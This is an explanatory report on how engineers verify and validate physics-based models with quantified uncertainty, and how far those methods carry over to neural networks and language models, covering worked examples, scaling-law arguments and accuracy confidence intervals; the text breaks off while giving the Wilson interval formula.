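# Verifying AI Systems Before Deployment by Validation with Quantified Uncertainty

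## How are physics-based models validated?

Engineers use computer models to predict how aircraft, reactors, medical implants and glaciers will behave, often under conditions they can't test by experiment. To decide how far to trust a model, they use a practice called verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ), which developed over several decades. They check the program, compare its predictions with measurements, and quantify the uncertainty in both. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes standards for VVUQ, and its portfolio ranges from solid mechanics and fluid flow to medical devices and nuclear power (ASME, 2026).

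Developers of AI systems face a similar decision before each release, since people will rely on a medical image classifier or a language model in situations that no one tested. How much of the engineers' method they can borrow depends on its assumptions, which are easiest to see in the field where engineers developed it.

### Terms

Engineers derive a *first-principles model* from known laws, such as conservation of mass and energy. A *learned model*, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data rather than from stated laws. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes the first approach as deductive, because engineers work out the consequences of equations, and the second as inductive, because an algorithm extracts relationships from examples. Those relationships may not be causal.

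*Verification* checks whether a program correctly solves its equations or meets its specification. *Validation* uses real-world data to check whether a model is accurate enough for its intended use. *Uncertainty quantification* estimates numerically how far a prediction or a measured score may be from the truth. In *Wholistic VVUQ and Increasing Verification & UQ Activities*, a talk from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Ferguson (2023) explains that verification compares results with mathematics, while validation compares them with experiments. A program can therefore pass verification even if it solves the wrong equations.

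Engineers validate a model for a particular *quantity of interest*, the output that somebody needs for a decision, rather than as a whole. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a committee report on the mathematics of the field, gives the example of a model that may predict a structural component's average stress well but its maximum stress badly. The intended use matters just as much, and engineers write it down as a *context of use*, which states what the model will be used for, by whom and under what conditions. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, uses the example of a traffic model, which planners should check against rush-hour data rather than data from a quiet Sunday morning.

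Uncertainty comes in two kinds. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from inherent randomness, such as gusts of wind that differ from one launch to the next. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge or data, such as a drag coefficient that nobody has measured well. NASA teaches that epistemic uncertainty is reducible and aleatory uncertainty is not, because more experiments will pin down the drag coefficient but will not make the wind vary less.

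Romero (2020) points out in *Relationships between ASME VV 10 & 20, AIAA CFD, and Real Space* that what an engineer can conclude from matching simulated and measured results depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. Suppose the bell curve of simulated results lies exactly over the bell curve of measured ones. If both curves show real scatter among many tested units, the model has reproduced the population. If they instead describe ignorance about one fixed number, the match is much weaker evidence that the model is accurate. The true simulated and measured values could each lie anywhere under their curves, so the model probably has some error.

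Engineers use "calibration" to mean adjusting a model to match data, but statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it to mean agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. From here on, this report calls the engineers' activity *parameter fitting* and uses *calibration* only for probabilities.

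"Validation" causes more confusion still. In machine learning a "validation set" is data that developers use for tuning, for instance to choose among several versions of a model, so it takes part in building the model. The closer relative of an engineer's validation data is the *test set*, data that developers keep out of training and use to measure performance. Even there the match is loose. Jakeman and colleagues contrast validation with cross-validation, a routine in which developers train on part of their data and score on the rest in rotation. Cross-validation estimates accuracy on data that resemble the training data, whereas the engineer wants to know whether the model is acceptable for a purpose. (Systems engineers have a third usage of "verification and validation", and ASME warns students not to mix it up with this one.)

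### Checking the program: manufactured solutions

Verification has two parts. In *code verification*, engineers look for mistakes in the program using a problem whose exact answer they already know. Equations worth solving by computer usually have no known exact answer, so engineers use the method of manufactured solutions, in which they choose an answer first and then work back to a problem that has it.

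Users can test a program that solves equations by choosing the answer first. For example, a program might solve u″ + u² = s, where the user supplies the source term s. If the chosen answer is u = sin x, substituting it into the left side gives s = −sin x + sin² x. Given that source term and the boundary values of sin x, the program should return sin x. Any convenient function will do, even one that describes nothing physical, because the test checks only the program's mathematics. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, recommends that users keep a suite of such cases and rerun it after every major release of the software.

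The program replaces smooth functions with values on a grid, which introduces an error. To pass, the program must do more than give a roughly correct answer: its error must shrink at a known rate as the grid gets finer. For a method with *second-order* accuracy, halving the spacing should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the observed order is one, and Jakeman and colleagues say the usual causes are a bug or a grid that is still too coarse for the theory to apply. This test can reveal a mistake in how the program treats one boundary, for example, even when every plot looks plausible.

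The National Research Council acknowledges that a complex program can pass a large number of tests and still contain errors. Such a program has many options, which users can combine in many ways.

### Estimating the numerical error: grid refinement

In *solution verification*, engineers work on the actual problem, which has no known answer. They estimate how much error the grid causes in the quantity of interest by refining the grid and tracking how the result changes.

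Suppose a program computes the deflection of a beam in millimetres on three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before, and returns 11.60, 10.40 and 10.10. Assume that the error behaves like a constant times the spacing h raised to some power p:

f(h) ≈ f_exact + C·h^p

The result changes by 1.20 from the coarse grid to the middle grid and by 0.30 from the middle grid to the fine grid. Under the assumed formula, halving the spacing divides the change by 2^p. The ratio of the changes is 1.20 / 0.30 = 4 = 2², so p = 2 and the results converge at second order.

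The same reasoning gives the error that remains on the fine grid. If that error is e, the error on the middle grid is 4e, and the two results differ by 3e. The observed difference is 0.30, so e = 0.10, and the estimate for an infinitely fine grid is 10.10 − 0.10 = 10.00. This method is called Richardson extrapolation. It implies errors of 1.60, 0.40 and 0.10 for the three runs, each a quarter of the one before.

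The formula has three unknowns (the exact value, C and p), so its fit to three results does not test it. The results can be checked against theory instead. The algorithm's designers proved that its order should be two, and the results give an order of two. If they had given an order of 1.3, the value of 10.00 would deserve little confidence. Shocks and singularities in the solution can cause such a shortfall even in a program with no bugs. In practice, engineers report the fine-grid value with a numerical uncertainty of about 0.10, often enlarged by a safety factor.

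Computing time limits how far a simulation can be refined more often than theory does. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026) works through a small case, a 200-gram ball launched at 50 metres per second and 45 degrees, where the quantity of interest is how far the ball flies. The program calculates the flight in short time steps, which serve as the grid. If 0.05 seconds is the shortest step that the available computing time allows, extrapolation puts the numerical error at about 2.8 metres in a flight of under 90 metres. Real simulations can take days per run and have irregular grids that cannot be refined uniformly, so their numerical error is harder to estimate.

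### Fitting the parameters, and why those data are then spent

Most physical models contain numbers that theory does not supply. The National Research Council illustrates this with balls dropped from a tower. The equations include gravity and air resistance. For the sake of the example, the Council treats both the acceleration g, which physicists know very precisely, and a friction coefficient as uncertain. At the start, g may lie anywhere between 8 and 12 metres per second squared and the friction coefficient between 0.2 and 2. Twelve timed drops of a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball, from heights of up to 60 metres, narrow these ranges to a small region of paired values that agree with the measurements.

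A fit can produce either one best value or a probability distribution over values. Jakeman and colleagues recommend the distribution, which the modeller obtains by Bayesian inference, starting with a range of plausible values and reweighting each by how well it accounts for the data. The distribution shows how much uncertainty remains after the fit, and the modeller can carry that uncertainty into the predictions.

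Once the twelve drop times have been used to fit the model, they can't also be used to validate it. The modeller chose the parameters to make the mismatch with those times small, so it would be small even if the equations were wrong. If the model leaves out air resistance, for example, the fitted value of g will be too low, because weaker gravity lengthens a fall much as air does. The model will still match the twelve times fairly well, but its predictions will be noticeably off for a lighter ball or a taller tower.

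Fitting and validation are often similar activities, as Ferguson, Rider and Kupresanin note in *Holistic, Hierarchical VVUQ as the Scientific Method for PSAAP*, a white paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Both compare model output with measurements, but a modeller who is fitting then changes the model, while one who is validating leaves it unchanged and records the discrepancy. The data for validation must therefore be independent of the data for fitting.

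Measurements also become less independent of a model as a team reuses them. Jakeman and colleagues advise teams whose model fails validation to gather more data or revise the model, and to repeat until the agreement is satisfactory. This is sensible, but a team that revises its model five times against the same measurements has, in effect, fitted the model to them. The National Research Council recommends *holdout tests*, in which the team withholds some measurements, predicts them with stated uncertainty, and only then looks at them. Each withheld measurement can provide an independent test only about once.

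### Comparing simulation with measurement

The ASME standard V&V 20, first issued in 2009 for fluid flow and heat transfer and now called VVUQ 20, gives a procedure for the comparison itself. It deals with one variable at one *validation point*, meaning one set of test conditions. Call the simulated value S and the measured value D. The comparison error is

E = S − D

Neither number is the truth. D contains a measurement error. S contains a numerical error, an error that it inherits from uncertain inputs, and the error that the engineer is after, the one due to the model's own assumptions. Subtracting D from S cancels the unknown true value, which leaves E equal to the model error plus the numerical and input errors minus the measurement error. The engineer cannot know these nuisance errors individually but can estimate their typical size, as standard uncertainties u_num, u_input and u_D.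 If the sources are independent, they combine as

u_val² = u_num² + u_input² + u_D²

The model error then lies within E ± k·u_val, where k depends on the desired confidence. If the combined errors follow a normal distribution, k = 2 gives about 95 percent confidence.

For example, if S = 102, D = 100, u_num = 1, u_input = 1.5 and u_D = 2, then E = 2 and u_val = √(1 + 2.25 + 4) ≈ 2.7. The gap is smaller than the uncertainty of the comparison. Errors in the measurement, inputs and numerical solution could therefore produce it on their own, so the comparison gives no evidence of a fault in the model.

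With k = 2, the model error could lie anywhere from about −3.4 to 7.4, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is accurate to within 2. A less precise experiment widens this range, which makes a result of "no significant difference" between model and data easier to obtain but weaker as evidence of accuracy. If better instruments and a finer grid had reduced u_val to 0.5 with E still at 2, the engineer would know far more about the model, because the comparison would show that its error was between 1 and 3.

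Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the standard's procedure estimates a model's error without regard to whether the model meets its requirements. If an error of 10 is acceptable for the application, the model with an estimated error between −3.4 and 7.4 is accurate enough. If the limit is 5, that model may or may not be accurate enough, and the model with the demonstrated error of 1 to 3 would be the safer choice.

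The formula assumes that the sources of error are independent. If one thermometer supplies both an input to the simulation and part of the measured result, its error enters twice, and the sum needs an extra term for the correlation. Having few measurements causes another problem. An interval's *coverage* is the share of cases in which it contains the true value, and with small samples this can be well below the stated figure. Romero reports a simple trial with eight samples, which is not an unusual number for an expensive physical test. The trial draws the samples from a normal distribution, fits a normal curve to them, and marks the range that should hold the middle 95 percent of the population. That range contains the true middle 95 percent only about 26 percent of the time.

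In ASME's launched-ball example, ten real launches averaged 80.26 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.01 metres. The engineers ran the model on 10,000 random combinations of air density, drag coefficient, launch speed and launch angle, which gave a mean range of 86.61 metres and a spread of 5.89 metres due to inputs. The model therefore overshoots by 6.35 metres. Combining the three uncertainties by the square-root rule gives about 6.8 metres, so the overshoot is again smaller than the uncertainty of the comparison.

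The users in the example need predictions accurate to within 7 metres. ASME adds the overshoot to the combined uncertainty, gets roughly 13 metres, and rejects the model for now. It offers this sum as a teaching device, not as a general rule. Uncertain inputs account for about three quarters of the combined variance, and the drag coefficient is the input that correlates most strongly with range, so the next steps are to measure drag better and then to shorten the time step.

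### When the equations themselves are wrong

ASME's example labels the 6.35-metre overshoot as model bias, or *model-form error*, which is the gap between a model and reality that remains even with the best parameter values. That label is premature because the drag coefficient is uncertain by 10 percent, and a value that is too low would make the simulated ball fly too far even if the equations were perfect. The equations also leave out wind and spin. A single measured overshoot cannot show whether the drag value or the equations caused it, and more measurements are only of limited help.

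The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan gave the problem its standard form in 2001. They wrote each measurement as the sum of a simulation, a discrepancy and a measurement error:

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the test conditions, θ for the unknown parameters, η for the computer model, and ε for measurement noise. The new term, δ(x), is the model's error at each condition even with the right θ. Kennedy and O'Hagan treated δ as an unknown smooth function, gave it a prior probability distribution (a Gaussian process, under which nearby conditions tend to have similar discrepancies), and estimated it together with θ. A modeller who leaves δ out assumes that the equations are exact, and the fit then adjusts θ to compensate for their errors. Including δ also improves predictions near the data. The National Research Council notes that if a model runs 10 percent low everywhere,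 one can simply raise its output.

Different combinations of θ and δ can give the same predictions. Suppose reality follows 2x − 0.1x², and the model is the straight line θx, where θ is a physical constant whose true value is 2. The discrepancy δ is then −0.1x². But θ = 1.7 with a discrepancy of 0.3x − 0.1x² gives the same sum at every x, so no number of measurements of y can show which combination is correct.

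Preferring the account that needs the smaller correction doesn't help either. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the true account has discrepancies of −0.1, −0.4 and −0.9, while the false one has 0.2, 0.2 and 0. An analyst who assumes that the model is nearly right will therefore choose the wrong constant and grow more confident in it with more data. The true account can be identified only with outside knowledge, such as a separate laboratory measurement of θ or a physical reason why δ must vanish at low speeds.

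Within the tested range, this confusion does little harm, because the model and its correction add up to the right answer however the total is split between them. Errors appear when an engineer carries the fitted constant into a different model or uses the line without its correction. At x = 10, the uncorrected lines from the two accounts give 17 and 20, but the true value is 10. The discrepancy function is itself learned from data, with no physical law behind it, and far from that data it gives little more than a wide error band. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* notes that model discrepancy is sometimes the dominant source of uncertainty in a prediction and is hard to estimate where relevant observations are missing.

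### Predicting outside the tested range

Observations are usually missing, because people build models mostly to learn what they cannot measure. Engineers call the conditions under which they tested a model its *validation domain*, and the conditions under which they will use it its *application domain*. Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* for much the same gap, between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use.

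Jakeman and colleagues use the example of predicting how much the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland will contribute to future sea level. The equations for a slow, viscous fluid describe the ice, but the friction between the glacier and the ground beneath it is unknown. In their version, which is loosely based on a study by He and co-workers, a neural network trained on physics simulations supplies the ice velocities within a larger physical model. The work proceeds through four sets of conditions.

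| Stage | What the model predicts | What there is to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The full state of an ice sheet in simple, idealised cases | Exact manufactured solutions |
| Parameter fitting | Surface velocity of the glacier in a steady state | Measured velocities, from which the modeller infers the friction |
| Validation | How fast the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, has moved in the last decade | Measured rates of movement |
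| Application | Change in the glacier's mass by 2100 | Nothing |

The physical processes get more complicated and the data get scarcer further down the table. People built the model for the last row, which has no data. Even a perfect validation result would be for a different quantity from the one in that row, in a cooler climate and over about a tenth of the time.

If the new conditions resembled the old ones, the last step could be justified statistically. One could assume *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of past and future cases carries no information, so that past cases can stand for future ones, and expect errors of about the size already seen. That assumption is clearly false for a glacier in a warming climate.

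Physical laws partly make up for the lack of observations from the future. Conservation of mass will still hold in 2100, so the glacier's mass then will equal its mass now, plus snowfall, minus melting and the ice that flows or breaks off into the sea. The balance of forces that drives the ice downhill will not change either. The modeller therefore knows in advance which terms can introduce errors, because they must be fitted or taken from outside forecasts: friction, snowfall, melting and the breaking-off of icebergs. The modeller can give each a range and run the model across all of them. A curve fitted to the last ten years of mass loss does not identify these sources of error. If extended far enough, it predicts a negative mass for the glacier, and nothing in the curve shows when its predictions stopped making sense.

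Still, conservation laws don't guarantee the parts of a model that are inferred from data. A friction map inferred from today's ice velocities, for example, may no longer hold once more meltwater reaches the bed. Jakeman and colleagues see progress in quantifying extrapolation error for models that embed a less reliable component in reliable equations, but they say that significant research remains for purely learned models.

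It is also not always clear when a prediction leaves the tested range. The National Research Council uses its dropped-ball model to predict the fall time of a softball from 100 metres, after tests with three other kinds of ball and a 60-metre tower. The height is an obvious extrapolation. The softball may be one too, because its size and density fall between those of the tested balls but its surface differs from theirs, and surface texture affects drag. If the list of relevant features grows to include texture, humidity, wind, spin and elasticity, nearly every new case lies outside the region enclosed by the tested cases, but a shorter list may omit something important. The National Research Council concludes that mathematics alone cannot determine how relevant past tests are, and that someone who knows the subject has to judge it.

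### Confirmed, never proved

In a 1994 article in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, if those words mean establishing its truth. Natural systems are open, so a model of one always depends on inputs and assumptions that its builders know incompletely. A model that agrees with observations may still be wrong, because two errors can cancel and quite different models can produce the same output. Oreskes and her colleagues argued that successful predictions *confirm* a model, more strongly as the predictions become more numerous and varied, but never prove it. They also objected to the terms themselves, because members of the public who hear that a model is "validated" will think it is true.

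The trade-off between θ and δ is a small example of what the critics describe, since two incompatible accounts give the same predictions. Their logic is right, and engineers mostly do not dispute it. Engineers reply that calling a model validated, as they define the term, is a weaker claim than calling it true. The National Research Council defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model", and Jakeman and colleagues say explicitly that it shows a model to be acceptable for a purpose, not universally correct. For example, a model that ignores air resistance is false but adequate for timing a bowling ball over ten metres.

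The reply works when someone can test whether the model is adequate for its purpose. A pump designer who needs flow rates to within 5 percent, at pressures a test rig can reach, can test whether the model is that accurate, and does not need to know whether it is ultimately true. The reply is weaker for the glacier model, because "adequate for predicting ice loss by 2100" is a claim about the future that no measurement today can settle. The case for that model rests on the conservation laws, on how accurate the fitted terms have been so far, and on expert judgement about whether they will remain so.

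## Which parts of that method fail for a learned model?

A machine-learning developer starts with examples instead of equations. Each example pairs an input with the right output. The developer then chooses the size of a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called *weights*. An optimisation program changes the weights until the network's outputs are close to those in the examples.

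Jakeman and colleagues find that people build learned and first-principles models differently but use them in much the same way. With either kind, they fit some inputs to observations, then run the model under new conditions. For learned models, the method's problems start in verification and carry over into parameter fitting and validation.

### Checking a program that has no equations

Manufactured solutions work because the equations determine what the program should return. A network that labels X-rays has no such equations, and the only source of right answers is a set of examples, which may contain mistakes. Developers can still test the training software like any other code, but these tests show less than usual. Programmers often measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. Jakeman and colleagues note that this figure means less for a learned model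 because its decision logic changes with every training run. A test can run every line of the program and still exercise very little of what the network has learned.

Jakeman and colleagues suggest a substitute that resembles a manufactured solution. The developer gives a network random weights, uses it to generate artificial data, and trains a second network on those data. Because the first network defines the right answer for every input, the developer can measure the second one's error exactly, on as many new inputs as needed. A large error suggests a fault in the training program, a poor optimiser or too few examples. A small error shows that the program can recover that kind of function, but is no evidence that it can learn to read X-rays.

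### No known rate of convergence

A grid method has a proven order of accuracy, so an engineer can tell when the error shrinks too slowly as the grid is refined. For most neural networks, nobody has proved such a rate except on narrow classes of problems. Networks also have no standard refinement step equivalent to halving the grid spacing. A developer with twice as much data could add layers, widen them or train for longer, and has no general procedure for choosing. Whichever they choose, the error often stops falling because the optimiser gets stuck at a mediocre solution.

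Suppose three networks, trained on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples, have test errors of 8.0, 6.0 and 5.5 percent. The error falls by 2.0 points and then by 0.5, a ratio of 4, so Richardson extrapolation gives an order of two and a limit of about 5.3 percent. But nobody has proved that the order should be two, so getting two confirms nothing. If retraining can also move each error by 0.4 points either way, the second drop could be anywhere from −0.3 to 1.3 points, which makes the ratio meaningless.

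According to Jakeman and colleagues, some learned models, including Gaussian processes and polynomial expansions, have enough theory for a proper convergence test. For other models, they still want developers to measure and report the error over a series of data amounts or model sizes, because even an unexplained trend helps in judging whether the model needs to change. They consider the current practice of measuring the error once on a test set insufficient as solution verification, because one score can't show such a trend.

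### Errors that training adds

A learned model has two kinds of error in addition to the usual numerical, input and parameter errors. *Sampling error* arises because the developer trained the model on a finite and perhaps noisy set of examples, and a different set would have produced a different model. *Optimisation error* is the gap between the weights the optimiser found and the best weights. Fitting a polynomial by least squares has practically no optimisation error, because a direct calculation gives the best coefficients. Training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, and the result depends on the *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator and so determines the initial weights and the order of the examples.

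Developers can estimate both errors by training the model repeatedly. Training ten times on the same data with different seeds shows how much the results vary because of optimisation, and training on different samples of the data shows how much they vary because of sampling. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a related project to split a signal classifier's uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic parts.

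Repeated training measures how reliable a training procedure is, but a developer releases one set of weights and has to measure the accuracy of those weights directly. Repeated training also misses any fault that all the runs share. If every training photograph shows a road in daylight, ten networks may agree closely about a road at night and all be wrong. For the largest models, even a second training run can be too expensive.

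### Model-form error with no physics to bound it

In ASME's example of the launched ball, the uncertainty analysis showed that the drag coefficient needed to be measured better. In *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI*, Coveney and Highfield (2025) point out that the same analysis of a neural network gives no such guidance. Even if an analyst identifies the weights that cause most of the uncertainty, those weights don't correspond to anything in the world that could be measured. The usual remedy is to collect more data of every kind.

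Physical laws also restrict how a model can be wrong. The glacier modeller knew in advance which terms could introduce errors, but no such list exists for a neural network. Coveney and Highfield cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the orbits of planets and then adapted it to related physics tasks. Newton's law of gravity could be derived from the data, since the second derivative of a trajectory gives the acceleration, but the model had learned shortcuts that worked for one task and failed on the others. Accurate predictions of orbits would not have revealed this.

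For the same reason, a learned model has no stated limits on where it is valid. A simplified flow model has stated assumptions, such as that the air moves much more slowly than sound, and an engineer can check whether a new case satisfies them. A network's assumptions are implicit in its training data. A developer can measure how far a new input lies from those data, but must first decide which features matter. The National Research Council faced the same problem with its softball example, and it is harder with images, which have millions of pixels.

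### Why foundation models are harder still

A *foundation model* is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), a chapter in a report on how the US Department of Energy might use such models, gives several reasons they are hard to verify. The models have billions of parameters. Their outputs can vary with the random starting weights, the hardware and the software libraries, which makes faults hard to trace. Their training data often contain little physical structure, so it is hard to tell whether a prediction, such as one of turbulent flow, respects the physics. Companies may also withhold the weights or the code.

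The committee concludes that VVUQ methods analogous to the traditional ones "do not exist for, or map directly onto, foundation models". It recommends that the Department lead the development of new ones. Until then, the committee would allow foundation models in exploratory research and advisory roles but not in the control, protection or licensing of hazardous systems.

That conclusion is broader than the chapter supports. The chapter also recommends comparing these models with experiments and trusted reference codes, which is ordinary validation. Secrecy about weights is a contractual obstacle rather than a mathematical one, and hardware differences affect conventional simulations too. The conclusion is most convincing for verification, because a learned model has no equation to solve and therefore no solution error to estimate.

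### What still works

Comparison with independent data still works for a learned model because it needs no equations. V&V 20 subtracts the measured value from the predicted value, and that subtraction is the same whether the prediction comes from a solver or a network. Learned models depend on this comparison more heavily than solvers do, and the National Academies expect AI in science to require more physical experiments.

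Developers should also compare a learned model with the best alternatives, including a conventional solver if there is one. Jakeman and colleagues cite a survey by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning had beaten standard methods at solving the equations of fluid flow. Of those papers, 79 percent had compared machine learning with a weak version of the standard method.

Where physical laws apply, they provide tests that need no measurements. If a network predicts the flow in a pipe, an engineer can compare the predicted inflow and outflow under any conditions, including ones nobody has tried. A mismatch proves the prediction wrong, but a prediction can conserve mass and still put the water in the wrong place.

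*Physics-informed neural networks* build such a test into training. The optimiser minimises a sum such as

(mismatch with data) + λ · (violation of the equations)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. This encourages the network to obey the equations but doesn't force it to, so some violation usually remains. The engineer can at least calculate it at any point. Other designs impose a law exactly, for example by having the network predict flows between neighbouring cells, so that whatever leaves one cell enters the next.

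*Hybrid models* go further by keeping the equations and learning only part of the model. In the glacier example, the network supplies ice velocities, and a conventional solver uses them to update the ice thickness. If the solver conserves mass, a wrong velocity will move ice to the wrong place but cannot create any. Engineers can also test the learned part separately. The National Academies describe learned models of small-scale turbulence that researchers check on standard flows before inserting them in a full solver. A network that passes these checks can still fail in the full solver, because its errors there change its own later inputs and small mistakes can build up.

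### What a formal proof establishes

Computer scientists can also prove that a network with fixed weights has a required property for every input in a given set. A program searches for a proof or a counterexample. Suppose a tiny network computes 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and the specification requires an output below 5 whenever x is between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 4. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs, whereas testing can check only finitely many. The true range is 0 to 3, so this quick method gives loose bounds. Large networks are hard to verify because the bounds tend to loosen further with each layer and exact methods can take far longer.

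Such a proof is verification in the engineer's sense, because it relates a program to a specification. A typical proof for an image classifier guarantees that changing every pixel's brightness by up to 1 percent will not change the label. It does not guarantee that the label was right, or that fog or a different scanner changes pixels by less than 1 percent. Nobody can write a condition on pixel values that expresses the property that matters most, such as "reports a tumour if and only if there is one".

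### The argument from scaling exponents

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that language models do have a known convergence rate, and that it is so slow that raising them to scientific standards of reliability is intractable. They take the rate from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which OpenAI researchers fitted curves to the results of many training runs. For the computing used in training, C, the curve is

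L(C) = (C_c / C)^α

where C_c is a constant and L is the *loss*. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the loss measures how little probability it gave, on average, to the word that actually came next.

Coveney and Succi treat the loss as an error. Under this formula, cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times the resources. The fitted exponents are 0.05 for computing, 0.075 for the number of parameters and 0.095 for the amount of data. Even a generous 0.1 implies ten billion times the resources. Random sampling, which scientists already consider slow, needs only a hundred times as much for the same gain. (They grant that an ordinary grid would do worse than a language model in a space of more than 20 dimensions.)

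The loss, however, cannot fall to zero. If a sentence could continue with any of ten equally likely words, a perfect model gives each a probability of one tenth and still has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, at that point. The 2020 formula has no term for this. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from DeepMind, added one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and E the loss of an ideal model. Only the loss above E reflects a fault in the model. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that α and β are both about 1/3. Training compute, C, grows as N times D, so if a developer increases N and D in the same proportion, each grows as the square root of C, and the loss above E falls as C^(−1/6).

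An analyst who ignores E will see an exponent much smaller than 1/6. The apparent exponent is 1/6 times the share of the loss above E, so it is 0.05 when that share is 30 percent.

| Method | What shrinks | Exponent | Extra computing for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order grid, waves in three dimensions | Numerical error | 1/2 | 100 times |
| Random sampling | Sampling error | 1/2 | 100 times |
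| Language model, 2020 formula | Total loss | 0.05 | 10²⁰ times |
| Language model, with E subtracted | Loss above E | 1/6 | 1 million times |

Liu and Gore present their exponents as a hypothesis that needs more testing, although the DeepMind data fit it fairly well. A millionfold increase would still take enormous resources, so Coveney and Succi are right that it is very hard to improve a model through extra training alone. But their most striking numbers are for a tenfold cut in loss, which is impossible once E, the loss that even a perfect model would have, is more than a tenth of the total.

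Coveney and Succi also offer reasons why the exponents are small. One is Calude and Longo's result that chance correlations multiply as a data set grows. If such correlations dominated what models learn, the loss on new text should stop falling as the training data grow. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that this has not happened yet.

The larger gap in the argument is the step from loss to correct answers. Coveney and Succi themselves call the loss a "pseudo-metric" and warn that a lower value need not mean better predictions. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a steadier link between loss and performance when the mix of training data stays the same, though even then a lower loss does not always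 bring better performance. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that the loss can keep falling along a power law on data sets where the model never becomes very accurate. So a slowly falling loss doesn't show that accuracy will rise slowly, and a falling loss doesn't prove that the model is reliable.

DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 60.0 to 67.6 percent, so the error rate fell by about a fifth. If exam errors fell as a power of computing with an exponent of 0.05, that gain would have taken almost 70 times as much computing. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

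Developers have since found other ways to improve models. Coveney and Succi's main example of diminishing returns is GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that relied on sheer size. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as its predecessor and, by their account, was not substantially better at mathematics and science. They contrast it with models such as o3, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem in steps. The 2020 exponents do not cover that kind of training. Scores on mathematics and programming tests have risen steeply since their article appeared, without anywhere near ten billion times the computing.

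A checker can also make up for an unreliable model. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred, 300 independent attempts will include a correct solution about 95 percent of the time, and a dependable checker will pick it out. Coveney and Succi see promise in having a language model propose answers and another component evaluate them. This works for computer code and formal mathematics, but not for questions whose answers are hard to check.

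The exponents therefore don't establish that language models can never be reliable enough for science. Coveney and Succi make a stronger argument when they contrast language models with simulation, where engineers can use theory to predict how much accuracy more computing will add. No comparable theory exists for the accuracy of a language model's answers.

### Joining theory with learning

Coveney and Highfield propose a remedy called "Big AI", in which developers build conservation laws and symmetries into the model, combine equations with learned components, and use uncertainty methods from physics-based modelling. They rate physics-informed models as better than purely learned ones on interpretability and uncertainty but worse on scalability, based on their own judgement rather than measurements.

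Physical models also have fitted parts, such as the glacier's friction and the constants in turbulence models. Jakeman and colleagues list parameter and model-structure errors for both physical and learned models. The two therefore differ in degree, but the difference still matters. Scientists can sometimes measure a fitted physical quantity in another way, and the equations limit the effect of a wrong value. In a purely learned model, everything is fitted, and nobody can check any individual weight against an independent measurement.

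Coveney and Highfield admit that their approach needs well-understood governing equations and may struggle in fields such as economics that lack them. Conversation and the appearance of tumours on X-rays also lack such equations, so developers of models that converse or detect tumours have to show accuracy mainly by testing against independent data.

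## How much does a test on real data prove about accuracy?

Statisticians can calculate how much a test on independent data proves about a model's accuracy without a theory of how the model works.

### Why a random sample needs no theory

Suppose a hospital takes 200,000 X-ray scans a year and wants to know how often a classifier labels them correctly. If staff draw 1,000 of the scans at random and experts check the labels, the share of correct labels in the sample will probably be close to the share for the whole year. This follows from the random draw alone, so it would also hold for a physics solver. Staff don't need to know how the classifier works, just as a pollster can estimate an election result without knowing why people vote as they do. The estimate's precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size.

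If the true accuracy is p, the number of right labels in n independent draws follows a binomial distribution. The observed share, p̂, typically misses p by about one *standard error*, which is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The textbook formula, called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If a system labels 950 of 1,000 examples correctly, its estimated accuracy is 95 percent, with a standard error of 0.69 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval from 93.6 to 96.4 percent. Over many such samples, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way should contain the system's true accuracy.

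The Wald formula works badly when the sample is small or the accuracy is close to 100 percent. After 20 right labels out of 20, it gives an interval with no width at all. The Wilson interval corrects this. With z = 1.96, it is

(np̂ + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z·√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)/(n + z²)

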